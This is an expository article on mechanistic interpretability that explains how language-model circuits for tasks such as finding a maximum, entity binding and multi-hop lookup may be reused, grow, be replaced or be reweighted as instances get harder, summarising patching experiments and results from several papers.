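# How circuits in language models change as instances of a task get harder

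## What a circuit is, and how it could change as a task gets harder

A circuit is the part of a neural network's computation that produces a particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject or adding two numbers. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a network does by studying its internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. Researchers have described circuits for many small tasks in language models. They often use short prompts built from a template, because a template yields thousands of near-identical examples that even small models get right.

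Real inputs are less uniform. A sum can have two digits or twelve, and a story two characters or twenty. If a model uses different parts or a different method for long sums, a circuit that researchers found on short ones may not describe what the model does on long ones. Relying on that circuit to predict or repair the model's behaviour could then lead to mistakes on the hard cases. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, connects this problem to generalisation using parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. A strong model should apply one algorithm to strings of any length. Because a model's capacity is finite, one that learned a separate algorithm for each length must fail at some length.

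### Layers that add to a running vector

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this process in a way that much circuit research has since adopted. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. What a layer adds remains available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it by adding the negative.

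A layer contains two kinds of parts. An attention head gives a weight to the current token and to each earlier one, with the weights summing to one, and copies a mixture of what it reads at those positions into the stream at the current position. A layer has several heads, which work in parallel. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms whatever the stream holds there. Roughly, heads move information between tokens, while MLPs process it and often supply stored facts. Write $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$ and ignore a normalisation step. Then

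$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once that layer's attention heads have added their output. After the last layer the model multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can split it into the amounts that the separate heads and MLPs added, a property that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, call central to mechanistic interpretability.

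The unembedding also works, though imperfectly, on the stream at middle layers. In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied it to the middle layers of GPT-2 and, in *interpreting GPT*, named the technique the logit lens. For each layer, it gives the token that the model would output if it stopped there. When a task needs several steps, the lens may show the layer at which an intermediate answer appears. Barez and colleagues note that middle layers may hold information in a form that the unembedding does not fit, and that the model may not use a token that a researcher can recover from the vector. Finding out what the model uses requires an intervention.

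### Finding the connections that matter

A component is any part of the network that a researcher can study separately, usually an attention head, an MLP layer or a single MLP neuron. Because all components share the residual stream, each can read the output of every earlier one. The model is therefore a graph, with components as its nodes and the possible flows of information between them as its edges. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. A circuit is a subgraph whose components and connections suffice to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Researchers choose how fine to make the graph. The models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 234 and 1,188 nodes if a node is a head or a whole MLP layer, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if a node is a neuron.

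The basic test is patching, which means copying an internal activation from a run on one input into a run on another. It needs pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. Hanna and colleagues pair "The keys on the cabinet", which calls for "are", with "The key on the cabinet", which calls for "is". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) divides the procedure into three runs. The first uses the clean prompt (here, the one with "keys") and stores every activation. The second uses the corrupted prompt (the one with "key"). The third repeats the clean prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the corrupted run. If the model's preference for "are" over "is" then collapses, that activation carried the number of the subject or something that depends on it. Researchers can also do the reverse, copying a single clean activation into a corrupted run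 to test whether it is enough to restore "are".

Testing every edge of GPT-2 small in this way on a thousand prompts would take more than 32 million runs. Edge attribution patching replaces them with an estimate. Take an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, and let $z_u$ and $z'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the clean and on the corrupted prompt. The attribution score of the edge is

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L,$$

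that is, the change in what $u$ sends, times the rate at which the model's loss $L$ responds to small changes in the input of $v$. (The loss is a number that rises as the model moves away from the right answer.) Two forward passes and one backward pass through the model give the scores of all edges at once. The estimate goes wrong where the loss happens to be flat around the clean prompt although a large change would matter. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points, five in their experiments, on the straight line between the two inputs. They call this EAP-IG, for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients.

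The researcher then averages each edge's score over all the prompts in a dataset, ranks the edges, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that reproduces enough of the model's behaviour. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this averaging assumes all the prompts are instances of one computation. It returns a single circuit, which they show can combine two mechanisms.

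### Scoring and comparing circuits

Faithfulness is the share of the full model's behaviour that survives when a researcher disables or replaces everything outside the circuit. Rai and colleagues use the same formula for it as Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, typically as the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer to the corrupted prompt. $m(G)$ is its value for the full model, $m(C)$ is its value when every edge outside the circuit $C$ carries its corrupted activation, and $m(\varnothing)$ is its value when all edges do. Suppose the logit of the right answer, "are", is 4 above that of "is" in the full model and 2 below it when all edges are corrupted. Then $m(G) = 4$ and $m(\varnothing) = -2$, so a circuit with $m(C) = 2.8$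 has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.8. A score of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The score can exceed 1, for instance when the circuit leaves out components that lower $m$, and it can fall below 0.

Studies differ in how much of the model's performance a circuit must recover. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, require 80 per cent, while the threshold in *Failure by Interference* (2025) is 0.9. Mueller and colleagues avoid a threshold by measuring faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from a thousandth of the model up to all of it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that small, reasonable-looking changes in how researchers disable the rest of the model often change the scores significantly.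 A comparison between easy and hard prompts therefore has to use the same procedure for both.

On hard prompts, the score can also become more sensitive to small changes in $m(C)$. Mueller and colleagues advise studying a task only in models that generally perform it well, but a model may be close to failing on hard instances, which shrinks the formula's denominator. In the example above, the denominator was 6, so a change of 0.2 in $m(C)$ moves the score by about 0.03. If the full model prefers the right answer by only 0.5, and $m(\varnothing)$ is −0.3, the denominator is 0.8 and the same change moves the score by 0.25.

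Researchers often compare two circuits by their edge overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them (the Jaccard similarity). It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no connections. Edge overlap measures similarity in wiring, but circuits with different wiring may still have the same mechanism, meaning that they carry out the same computation. A model often has redundant routes for the same information, and small differences between datasets can change which route ranks higher. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a difference in structure is not enough to show a difference in mechanism, and they recommend also testing each circuit on the other circuit's dataset.

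### One rule, one growing quantity

Here, a harder instance is one where the rule from input to output stays the same but one quantity grows, such as the number of entities to track, the digits in a sum, the depth of nesting in a sentence or the number of hops. A hop is one lookup or one relation in a chain that the model must follow to reach the answer. Sun divides the addition of two numbers into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. Rai and colleagues take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary", and build a version with three people. They also change the syntax or replace the names with single letters. These two changes alter the wording without giving the model more to work out.

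Increasing the chosen quantity usually changes other features of the prompt too. Adding characters makes the prompt longer and may put the relevant character further from the question. Either change could alter the circuit, so a careful comparison includes prompts that are long but easy.

### Four things that could happen

Suppose a model reads a list of different whole numbers and must output the largest. The task gets harder as the list gets longer. On lists of four numbers, researchers find a circuit of 40 edges. Its central component is one attention head, the comparing head, which puts most of its attention on the largest number and copies it to the output. The researchers then repeat the search on lists of 32 numbers.

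Researchers may find reuse, meaning that the same components do the same job on longer lists. The circuit still has about 40 edges, and its overlap with the short-list circuit is about as high as the overlap between two searches on lists of equal length, which is itself below 1 because the search is noisy. Any additional errors are near misses of the kind the model already made on short lists, such as giving the second-largest number.

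With growth, the model still compares numbers but uses more components or layers. One head can handle perhaps eight numbers. On a longer list, several heads each pick out the largest number in one part of the list, and a head in a later layer compares those numbers. The circuit gets bigger if researchers add edges until they reach a set faithfulness, but not if they always keep the top 5 per cent of edges, which fixes its size. Overlap falls even when no part of the old circuit has dropped out. If the new circuit has 100 edges, including all 40 of the old ones, the overlap is 40/100, or 0.4. The share of the small circuit that lies inside the large one is a better guide. Accuracy should hold up until the model runs out of heads or layers. After that, its wrong answers should be numbers that are the largest in some part of the list.

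Replacement means that a different mechanism handles the long lists. For example, on lists of more than ten numbers, the comparing head might contribute nothing while other components copy the last number in the list to the output. The new circuit could be larger or smaller than the old one, though a crude rule like this may well need fewer edges. If it has 35 edges and shares 10 with the old circuit, because both must read in the digits and write out an answer, the overlap is 10/65, or about 0.15. The model's errors would also change at that length, from near misses to the last number in the list, however small. If the model switched to another exact method instead, its errors might not reveal the change.

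In reweighting, both mechanisms run on every list and add to the residual stream, but their relative contributions to the answer change as the list gets longer. Suppose the comparing head gives each smaller number a tenth of the attention that it gives the largest. On a list of $n$ numbers, the largest then gets a weight of $1/(1 + 0.1(n-1))$, which is 0.77 for four numbers and 0.24 for 32. If the head adds 8 times that weight to the logit of the largest number, it adds 6.2 on the short list and 2.0 on the long one. The last-number rule adds 2.5 to the logit of the final number at any length. Ignoring the small amount that the head adds to the other numbers, the model answers with the largest number on the short list (6.2 against 2.5) and the final number on the long list (2.5 against 2.0). Errors become more common as lists get longer, and in nearly all of them the model answers with the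 final number.

Circuit size and edge overlap may barely change under this shift, since every component that was active before is still active. They may also exaggerate the shift. If the edges of the last-number rule score just below the cut-off on short lists and just above it on long ones, they appear only in the circuit for long lists, and reweighting looks like replacement. Sun avoids the cut-off by keeping every edge's score, in what he calls a soft circuit, and comparing how two soft circuits rank the edges.

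The last-number rule is an example of a fallback heuristic, a cruder rule that decides the answer when the more exact mechanism is too weak or overloaded. Such a rule can take over by replacement or by reweighting. Both produce the same wrong answers on long lists, but researchers can distinguish them by disabling the rule's components on short lists. Under reweighting, the rule is already active on short lists, so disabling it raises the largest number's lead over the final one from 3.7 to 6.2. Under replacement, the rule is inactive on short lists, so disabling it changes nothing. The two cases also differ in whether disabling the rule on a long list restores the right answer. It does if the comparing head still adds its 2.0, but if the head has stopped contributing, the model is left with no method for choosing an answer.

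## More entities to keep track of

To answer "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model has to connect each person with the food they love, which researchers call binding. These pairings exist only in the prompt, so the model cannot recall them from its weights as it might recall the capital of France. It has to record them in its activations as it reads the list and use that record when it reaches the question.

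Early experiments, mostly on lists of two or three pairs, suggested that models retrieve the answer by its place in the list. For example, if "pie" is in the second clause, the model answers with the person in the second clause. On lists of 20 pairs, this method works reliably only near the two ends.

### Retrieval by place in the list

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave models short passages stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city one of them lives in. They proposed that the model gives each person-country pair a label, called a binding ID, and adds it as a vector to the residual stream at both the person and the country. The label does not depend on which person or country is in the pair. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose label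 matches the person's.

To test this, they averaged over 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first pair's label and the second's, then used that difference to swap labels. Without a swap, LLaMA-30b answered at least 99 per cent of the questions correctly. When they swapped the labels on the two countries, accuracy fell to 0 per cent on questions about the first person and 3 per cent on questions about the second. When they also swapped the labels on the two people, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97 per cent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect.

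The label depends on the order of the pairs, not on how far into the text they come. Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position encodings to swap the two people's positions in the attention computation, and the answers hardly changed. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, call the label an ordering ID. They used lists of seven pairs, such as "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M". In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, they found a direction along which a box's value rises with its place in the list. Adding filler words before the list moved every box further into the text, but the boxes' values on this direction barely correlated with the filler's length.

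*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how a model can turn such a label into an answer through a path called a lookback. As the model processes the list, it stores a copy of the ordering ID (the address) at the same token as the word it may need later (the payload). When it reaches the question, it places another copy of the ID (the pointer) at the last token. An attention head then compares the pointer with the addresses at earlier tokens, attends mostly to the token whose address matches, and copies that token's payload.

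An experiment in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) supports the idea that the model goes back to the list when it has to produce an answer. The text assigned colours to two entities. At the target entity's token, the target's colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other entity's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. A model that carried each pairing forward in a separate store should have shown a larger and more lasting difference.

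### Weak points at seven pairs

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the ordering direction controls the answer by adding steps of a fixed size to the first box's value on that direction. If it does, one step should make the model name the contents of the second box, two steps those of the third, and so on. This roughly held on average, but individual lists were less regular. In one list, the boxes held coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat, in that order. One to six steps produced stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, so three steps gave the map again instead of the coat. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the list covers a range of values on the direction, so a step can stay inside one range or jump over the next.

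Feng and Steinhardt had found a related problem with two pairs. When they moved the two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. A longer list needs more labels, and unless they cover a wider range, neighbouring ones will be harder to tell apart.

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) identified a circuit of 72 attention heads that Llama-7B uses to answer questions about the contents of seven boxes. Five heads collect information about the clause that mentions the queried box. Another 20 detect where in the list the right object is, seven pass that position to the last token, and 40 use it to attend to the object and copy it. Patching showed that most heads in the two middle steps carried the object's position, rather than the object itself or the letter on the box.

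On its own, this circuit was as accurate as the full model, though the full model was right only 66 per cent of the time, against 14 per cent for guessing. When the researchers removed the seven heads that pass on the position, the circuit's accuracy fell to 2 per cent, but the full model's fell only to 23 per cent. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and heads outside it must also contribute. They could be backups for the same mechanism or part of a different one, and the experiment does not show which.

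The same paper describes a circuit that grew because of training, not because of longer lists. A version of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic answered 82 per cent of the box questions correctly. Its circuit had 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72, and the groups of heads had the same functions as before.

### Three kinds of pointer

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) extended the lists to 20 groups of entities and found that position in the list explains only part of what models do. They describe three mechanisms, which differ in what the pointer at the last token contains. Suppose one of the clauses is "Tim loves tea".

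The positional mechanism uses the clause's place in the list, as in the earlier account. If the question is about the fourth clause, the pointer effectively means "fourth", and the model retrieves what it needs from that clause.

The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question. If the question is what Tim loves, the pointer contains "Tim", and the model retrieves the food it stored with that name. This works because "Tim" comes before "tea", so the model has already read the name when it processes "tea" and can store it there as an address.

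The model cannot do this for the reverse question, "Who loves tea?". Attention in these models only reaches backwards, so when the model processes "Tim" it has not yet read "tea" and cannot store that word beside the name. Instead, it uses what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the reflexive mechanism. When the model reaches "tea", it stores a pointer there that leads back to "Tim". When "tea" appears again in the question, the model attends to the first "tea" and copies the pointer from it. The model then passes the pointer to the last token and uses it there to retrieve the name. The mechanism is reflexive because the pointer comes from the entity it leads to.

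The detour adds a retrieval stage, and its traces appear earlier in the network. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, the entity tokens held the reflexive information in layers 6 to 12 and the positional and lexical information in layers 12 to 19. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also blocked attention from the query word in the question to its earlier copy in the list and to the token after that copy. When the answer came before the query word in the list, blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 cut accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came after it, accuracy was still 90 per cent even with attention blocked from the query word to every entity in the list, in every layer, so the model can evidently make a lexical pointer from the question alone.

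### One patch, three predictions

On an ordinary prompt, the three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so it is impossible to tell from the output which of them produced it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for which a single patch makes the mechanisms lead to different answers.

In their example, the original prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. It asks what Tim loves, and the model answers "tea". The second prompt rearranges the same words so that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and it asks what Ann loves. The researchers run the model on the second prompt, take the residual stream at the last token just before the model retrieves the answer, and copy it into the run on the original prompt. The model then uses the pointer from the second prompt to look up an answer in the original list.

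| Mechanism | Pointer from the second prompt | Matching clause in the original | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional | second place | Joe loves jam | jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ann loves ale | ale |
| Reflexive | the token "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the answer remains "tea".

"Pie" is also the correct answer to the second prompt, so the patch in the last row might have copied a finished answer instead of a pointer. To check, the researchers changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that is not in the original. A copied answer would have made the model output "cod". The model did not do so when they patched at the usual layer, but it did when they patched one layer later. This suggests that the vector at the usual layer held a pointer that had nothing to match. The later patch also rules out the possibility that the model avoids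 words missing from its prompt.

### Lists of twenty

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote ten tasks about subjects such as objects in boxes, musicians and their instruments, and entries in Python dictionaries. They ran all nine models on two of the tasks, and two of the models on all ten. In nine of the tasks, each group contains three related entities, as in "John performed rock music on the piano", so a question can ask for the first, middle or last.

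The pattern was similar across models and tasks. When the patched pointer led to the beginning or end of a list of 20 groups, the model nearly always gave the answer that the positional mechanism predicts, but when it led to the middle, Gemma 2 2B did so only about 20 per cent of the time. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the other answers. The reflexive mechanism had more influence when the question asked for the first entity in a group, and the lexical mechanism had more when it asked for the last. Both had influence when it asked for an entity in the middle of the group.

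Some answers matched none of the three predictions, but most of these came from groups close to the one the positional pointer indicated. For example, a pointer to the tenth group might lead to an answer from the ninth or eleventh. So the positional mechanism still identifies the approximate position in the list, though often not the exact one.

The 20 per cent figure comes from patches in which the researchers made the mechanisms conflict. It measures the mechanisms' relative strength, not how often the models correctly answer questions about the middle of a list. When the researchers made the positional pointer agree with the lexical or the reflexive one, the model consistently chose the entity to which both led. The mechanisms' relative strength varies by position within a list, which is a reason to search for circuits separately for each queried position.

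### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula that predicts the output from the three pointers. Let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the groups to which the positional, lexical and reflexive pointers lead. The predicted logit for the candidate answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

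The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise the logit of a single candidate. The positional term is a bell curve $\mathcal{N}$ around group $i_P$, which also raises the neighbours. Its width depends on the place in a list of $n$ groups:

$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\left(\frac{i_P}{n}\right)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma.$$

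The researchers fitted the weights and the three constants to patching results. In the fit they plot, the curve is narrow at the start of the list, wide in the middle and narrower towards the end.

A bell curve gets lower as it gets wider, which is enough to change which mechanism has the larger effect. This example uses invented values, $w_{\text{pos}} = 20$ and a lexical weight of 5, and leaves out the reflexive term. Near the start of the list, where the width is 1, the positional term adds 8.0 to the logit of the group it favours and 4.8 to the next one. If the lexical pointer leads to a distant group, the positional mechanism wins by 8.0 to 5. In the middle, where the width is 4, the positional term adds only 2.0 to the group it favours and 1.9 to each neighbour, so the lexical mechanism wins, although its contribution is still 5. On an ordinary prompt, both pointers lead to the same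 group, which in the middle of the list gets 7.0 while each neighbour gets 1.9. Without the lexical term, that group would get 2.0, only 0.1 more than its neighbours.

The music task with 20 groups has 8,000 combinations of the three pointers. For each combination, the researchers ran 150 patches on Gemma 2 2B and averaged the model's probabilities over the 20 candidates. They fitted the formula to 70 per cent of the combinations and tested it on another 15 per cent. They scored it with Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 when two probability distributions are identical and 0 when they do not overlap. The formula averaged 0.95, which the paper reports as 95 per cent agreement. This figure measures how similar the distributions are, not the share of answers the formula gets right.

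The table shows the scores of the full formula and of reduced versions, according to which entity in the group the question asks for.

| Version | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Positional bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
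| All probability on the group at $i_P$ | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Removing the lexical term makes little difference when the answer comes first in its group, as backward-looking attention would suggest. The same is true of removing the reflexive term when the answer comes last. The older account, which puts all the probability on one position, does worse than treating every group as equally likely. Much of that failure comes from treating the position as exact, since a blurred positional signal alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84.

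The formula simplifies how the mechanisms interact, because it only adds its terms together. In the model's logits, the lexical signal strengthened and the positional signal weakened when the two pointers led to nearby groups. But the lexical signal weakened when its group was close to the reflexive mechanism's group.

### Replacement or reweighting

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms might appear only when a list is long, in which case they would replace the mechanism used on short lists, or at least add to it. Or they might already run on short lists, where a precise positional signal hides their effect. Longer lists would then cause reweighting.

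Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the patches on two models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, for every list length from 3 to 20. At every length, the positional mechanism remained effective at the beginning and end of the list. Its influence in the middle declined as the list grew, and they report no length at which another mechanism suddenly took over. They also trained a simple classifier to read an entity's place in the list from the model's activations. Middle places were harder to read than the ends, and the difficulty grew from 5 to 20 groups, which fits a signal that gradually becomes less precise.

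As with the logit lens, the model may not use the information a classifier can read. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one trait. At each character's tokens, their classifier could read that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's with high accuracy. It was less accurate for earlier characters, except the first. But when asked which character had a certain trait, the model used only what it had stored at that character's own tokens. The patching results are therefore better evidence about the positional signal than the classifier results are.

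To separate the effect of the number of groups from that of prompt length, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the lists of 3 to 19 groups with sentences that mention no entities, until every prompt was as long as the one with 20 groups. The padded lists gave much the same results as unpadded lists with the same number of groups. If length were responsible, their results should have resembled those for 20 groups.

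Much larger amounts of filler did have an effect, in a different direction. When the researchers put up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups in the boxes task, the lexical mechanism in Gemma 2 2B lost influence, while the positional mechanism and the near misses around it gained some. With about 10,000 tokens of padding, the positional signal almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group. Here the model falls back on the blurred positional signal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

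The positional mechanism stays active on long lists alongside the lexical and reflexive mechanisms. Leaving it out of the formula lowers the score to about 0.67. In another experiment, the researchers patched in lexical or reflexive pointers to words that were missing from the original prompt. Those pointers had nothing to match, so the model relied on the positional mechanism and gave answers scattered around the list position it indicated.

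There is less direct evidence that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms are active on short lists, but the fitted weights for long lists suggest they may be. For questions about the middle entity in a group, the weights of both mechanisms rise again at the end of the list, where the positional mechanism dominates. So a mechanism can be strong at some point in the list but look unimportant in the patching results because the positional signal there is even stronger.

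Feng and Steinhardt's results on two pairs are compatible with this but do not prove it. After they swapped the labels on the countries, the model answered according to the labels almost every time, even though the countries' tokens could still have contained the names of the right people. Either those names were not there or the labels outweighed them. None of these papers reports a decisive test, which would involve removing the positional signal from a list of two or three pairs and checking whether the model could still answer. Reweighting is the better explanation of the evidence, though this is more certain for long lists than for short ones.

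Recall itself also tends to decline gradually. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave 12 models with up to about 3 billion parameters between 1 and 64 pairs to remember. Eleven of them recalled a single pair at least 91 per cent of the time. In those whose limit they could measure, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size multiplied that number of pairs by about 1.8. A gradual decline is consistent with a signal that weakens by degrees, but it is weak evidence for one, because they fitted smooth curves, which would hide a sudden switch, and their experiments do not establish which mechanism the models use.

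### The balance depends on the architecture

The nine models in *Mixing Mechanisms* all use rotary position embedding (RoPE) in every layer, which makes attention sensitive to the distance between tokens. Many newer models handle position differently from layer to layer. For example, some layers may attend only to a window of nearby text, while others attend to all of it but have no explicit position encoding. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) applied the same patching test to 22 models of both kinds, with 20 entities in each list.

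They divided the share of answers that followed the positional mechanism by the combined share that followed the lexical and reflexive ones. This ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 models with uniform RoPE and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrid models. Of the answers that matched any of the three mechanisms, the positional one accounted for between 22 per cent (in Gemma 4 2B) and 65 per cent (in Qwen2.5 72B). In every model with uniform RoPE, it was the most common of the three over the list as a whole, even though it is weak in the middle.

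These models differ in many other respects, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models, each with 665 million parameters, trained with the same settings. The ratio was 0.30 with uniform RoPE and 0.40 when half of the layers could attend only to nearby text. It fell to 0.14 when the remaining layers also lost their position encoding. A classifier's accuracy at reading an entity's place in the list fell from 94.8 per cent with uniform RoPE to 82.7 per cent in this last model, while its accuracy at reading the object paired with a box stayed at about 99 per cent. As with longer lists, a less precise record of position accompanied more use of the words themselves, but here the models had learned a different balance during training.

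Relying on words can also make a task harder. In a test that asked for several values stored under one key in a long text, the small model with no position encoding in its full-range layers scored 80.8 per cent, and the one with uniform RoPE scored 35.0 per cent. But the uniform model did better when the task was to pick one of four competing keys, each made of four words. It scored 97.0 per cent against 88.2 when the keys had no words in common, and 84.6 against 57.4 when they shared two of their four words. Both versions had the same number of keys, so the similarity between keys made the task harder, and the model that depended more on words lost more accuracy.

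## More hops in models trained on multi-hop lookup

"Who loves pie?" takes one lookup, however long the list of people is. "Who is the teacher of the friend of Ann?" takes two, because the model has to find Ann's friend, say Ben, and then Ben's teacher. Ben is a bridge entity, meaning the question does not name him but the next lookup depends on him. A question that chains $k$ relations is a $k$-hop question.

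To find the teacher of Ann's friend, a model that writes out its reasoning can first write "Ann's friend is Ben" and then read Ben's name like any other word. If the model has to answer immediately, it gets only one pass through its layers. Each layer can use only the output of earlier layers, so the model has to look up Ben's teacher in a later layer than the one where it finds Ben. If the model follows the chain hop by hop, a longer chain needs more layers.

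Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained from scratch on invented facts, which lets them control what the models have seen. Large pretrained models may use their layers differently.

### Two hops, learned late

Much of the layered picture of two-hop lookup comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues' *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024). They invented 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, then trained an eight-layer transformer on all the single facts and a sample of two-hop questions. After about 14,000 steps, the model answered over 99 per cent of its training questions correctly, but its accuracy on new questions had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. When they trained it for roughly 50 times as long, its accuracy on new questions approached 100 per cent. This late jump from fitting the training data to generalising is called grokking.

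Each question consisted of an entity, then a first relation, then a second relation. Using patching and the logit lens, Wang and colleagues found that the layers up to layer 5 look up the bridge entity and store it at the first relation's token. The layers above combine it with the second relation to look up the answer. Before grokking, the stored bridge entity had very little effect on the answer, so they concluded that the model was mostly memorising whole questions at that stage. By contrast, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, on familiar kinds of question, a transformer that shares its weights between layers followed the same reasoning path before and after grokking.

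In an ordinary transformer, the lower and upper layers have separate weights, so the model needs a copy of a fact in each to use it in either hop. Training doesn't push the model to store the upper copy unless some training question uses the fact as a second hop. Wang and colleagues left 5 per cent of the facts out of all the two-hop training questions. The model learned these facts individually but could not combine them, even after 2 million steps. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on another eight-layer model. The bridge entity appeared in that model's activations, but only from about layer 7, too late for a second lookup.

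### The data cost of three and four hops

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, extended the task to three and four hops. They invented 500 people in five tiers and gave each person 20 relations, such as "instructor" or "advisor", each leading to someone in the tier above. The training text contained a profile of every person and a sample of $k$-hop questions with answers but no intermediate steps. For each $k$, they trained a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 small architecture and tested it on unseen questions. They also built a smaller dataset with 250 people and 10 relations.

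The table shows the smallest training set they tried that gave an accuracy above 80 per cent.

| Dataset | Hops | Possible questions | Training questions | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 99.8 |
| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 99.9 |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 96.4 |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 99.9 |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 94.6 |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 100 |

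On the larger dataset, each extra hop multiplied the amount of training data required by ten. The four-hop model got only 6.3 per cent of questions right when trained on half the data it needed. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, though they tested only three values of $k$ and a few training set sizes. The number of possible questions grew even faster, so the share needed for training fell from a half to an eighth.

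The amount of training data needed depends mostly on the number of possible combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions, 20,000 training questions were enough for four hops, although the model still had to chain four facts. Larger models did not help much. On the smaller dataset, versions with up to 770 million parameters needed as much training data as GPT-2 small.

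### One entity after another

To find out where each lookup happens in the four-hop model, Yao and colleagues paired each question with another whose chain differed in one entity. They patched the residual stream at the last token, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

Changing the first intermediate entity had its largest effect in layer 1 and little effect later. The second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3, the third in deeper layers, and the fourth, which is the answer, in deeper layers still. Once the model has used an entity to find the next one, it no longer uses the earlier entity.

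All of this happened at the last token, whereas Wang and colleagues found the bridge entity at an earlier one. Word order probably explains the difference. Yao and colleagues' questions name the person after all the relations, so the model cannot start the first lookup until near the end of the prompt.

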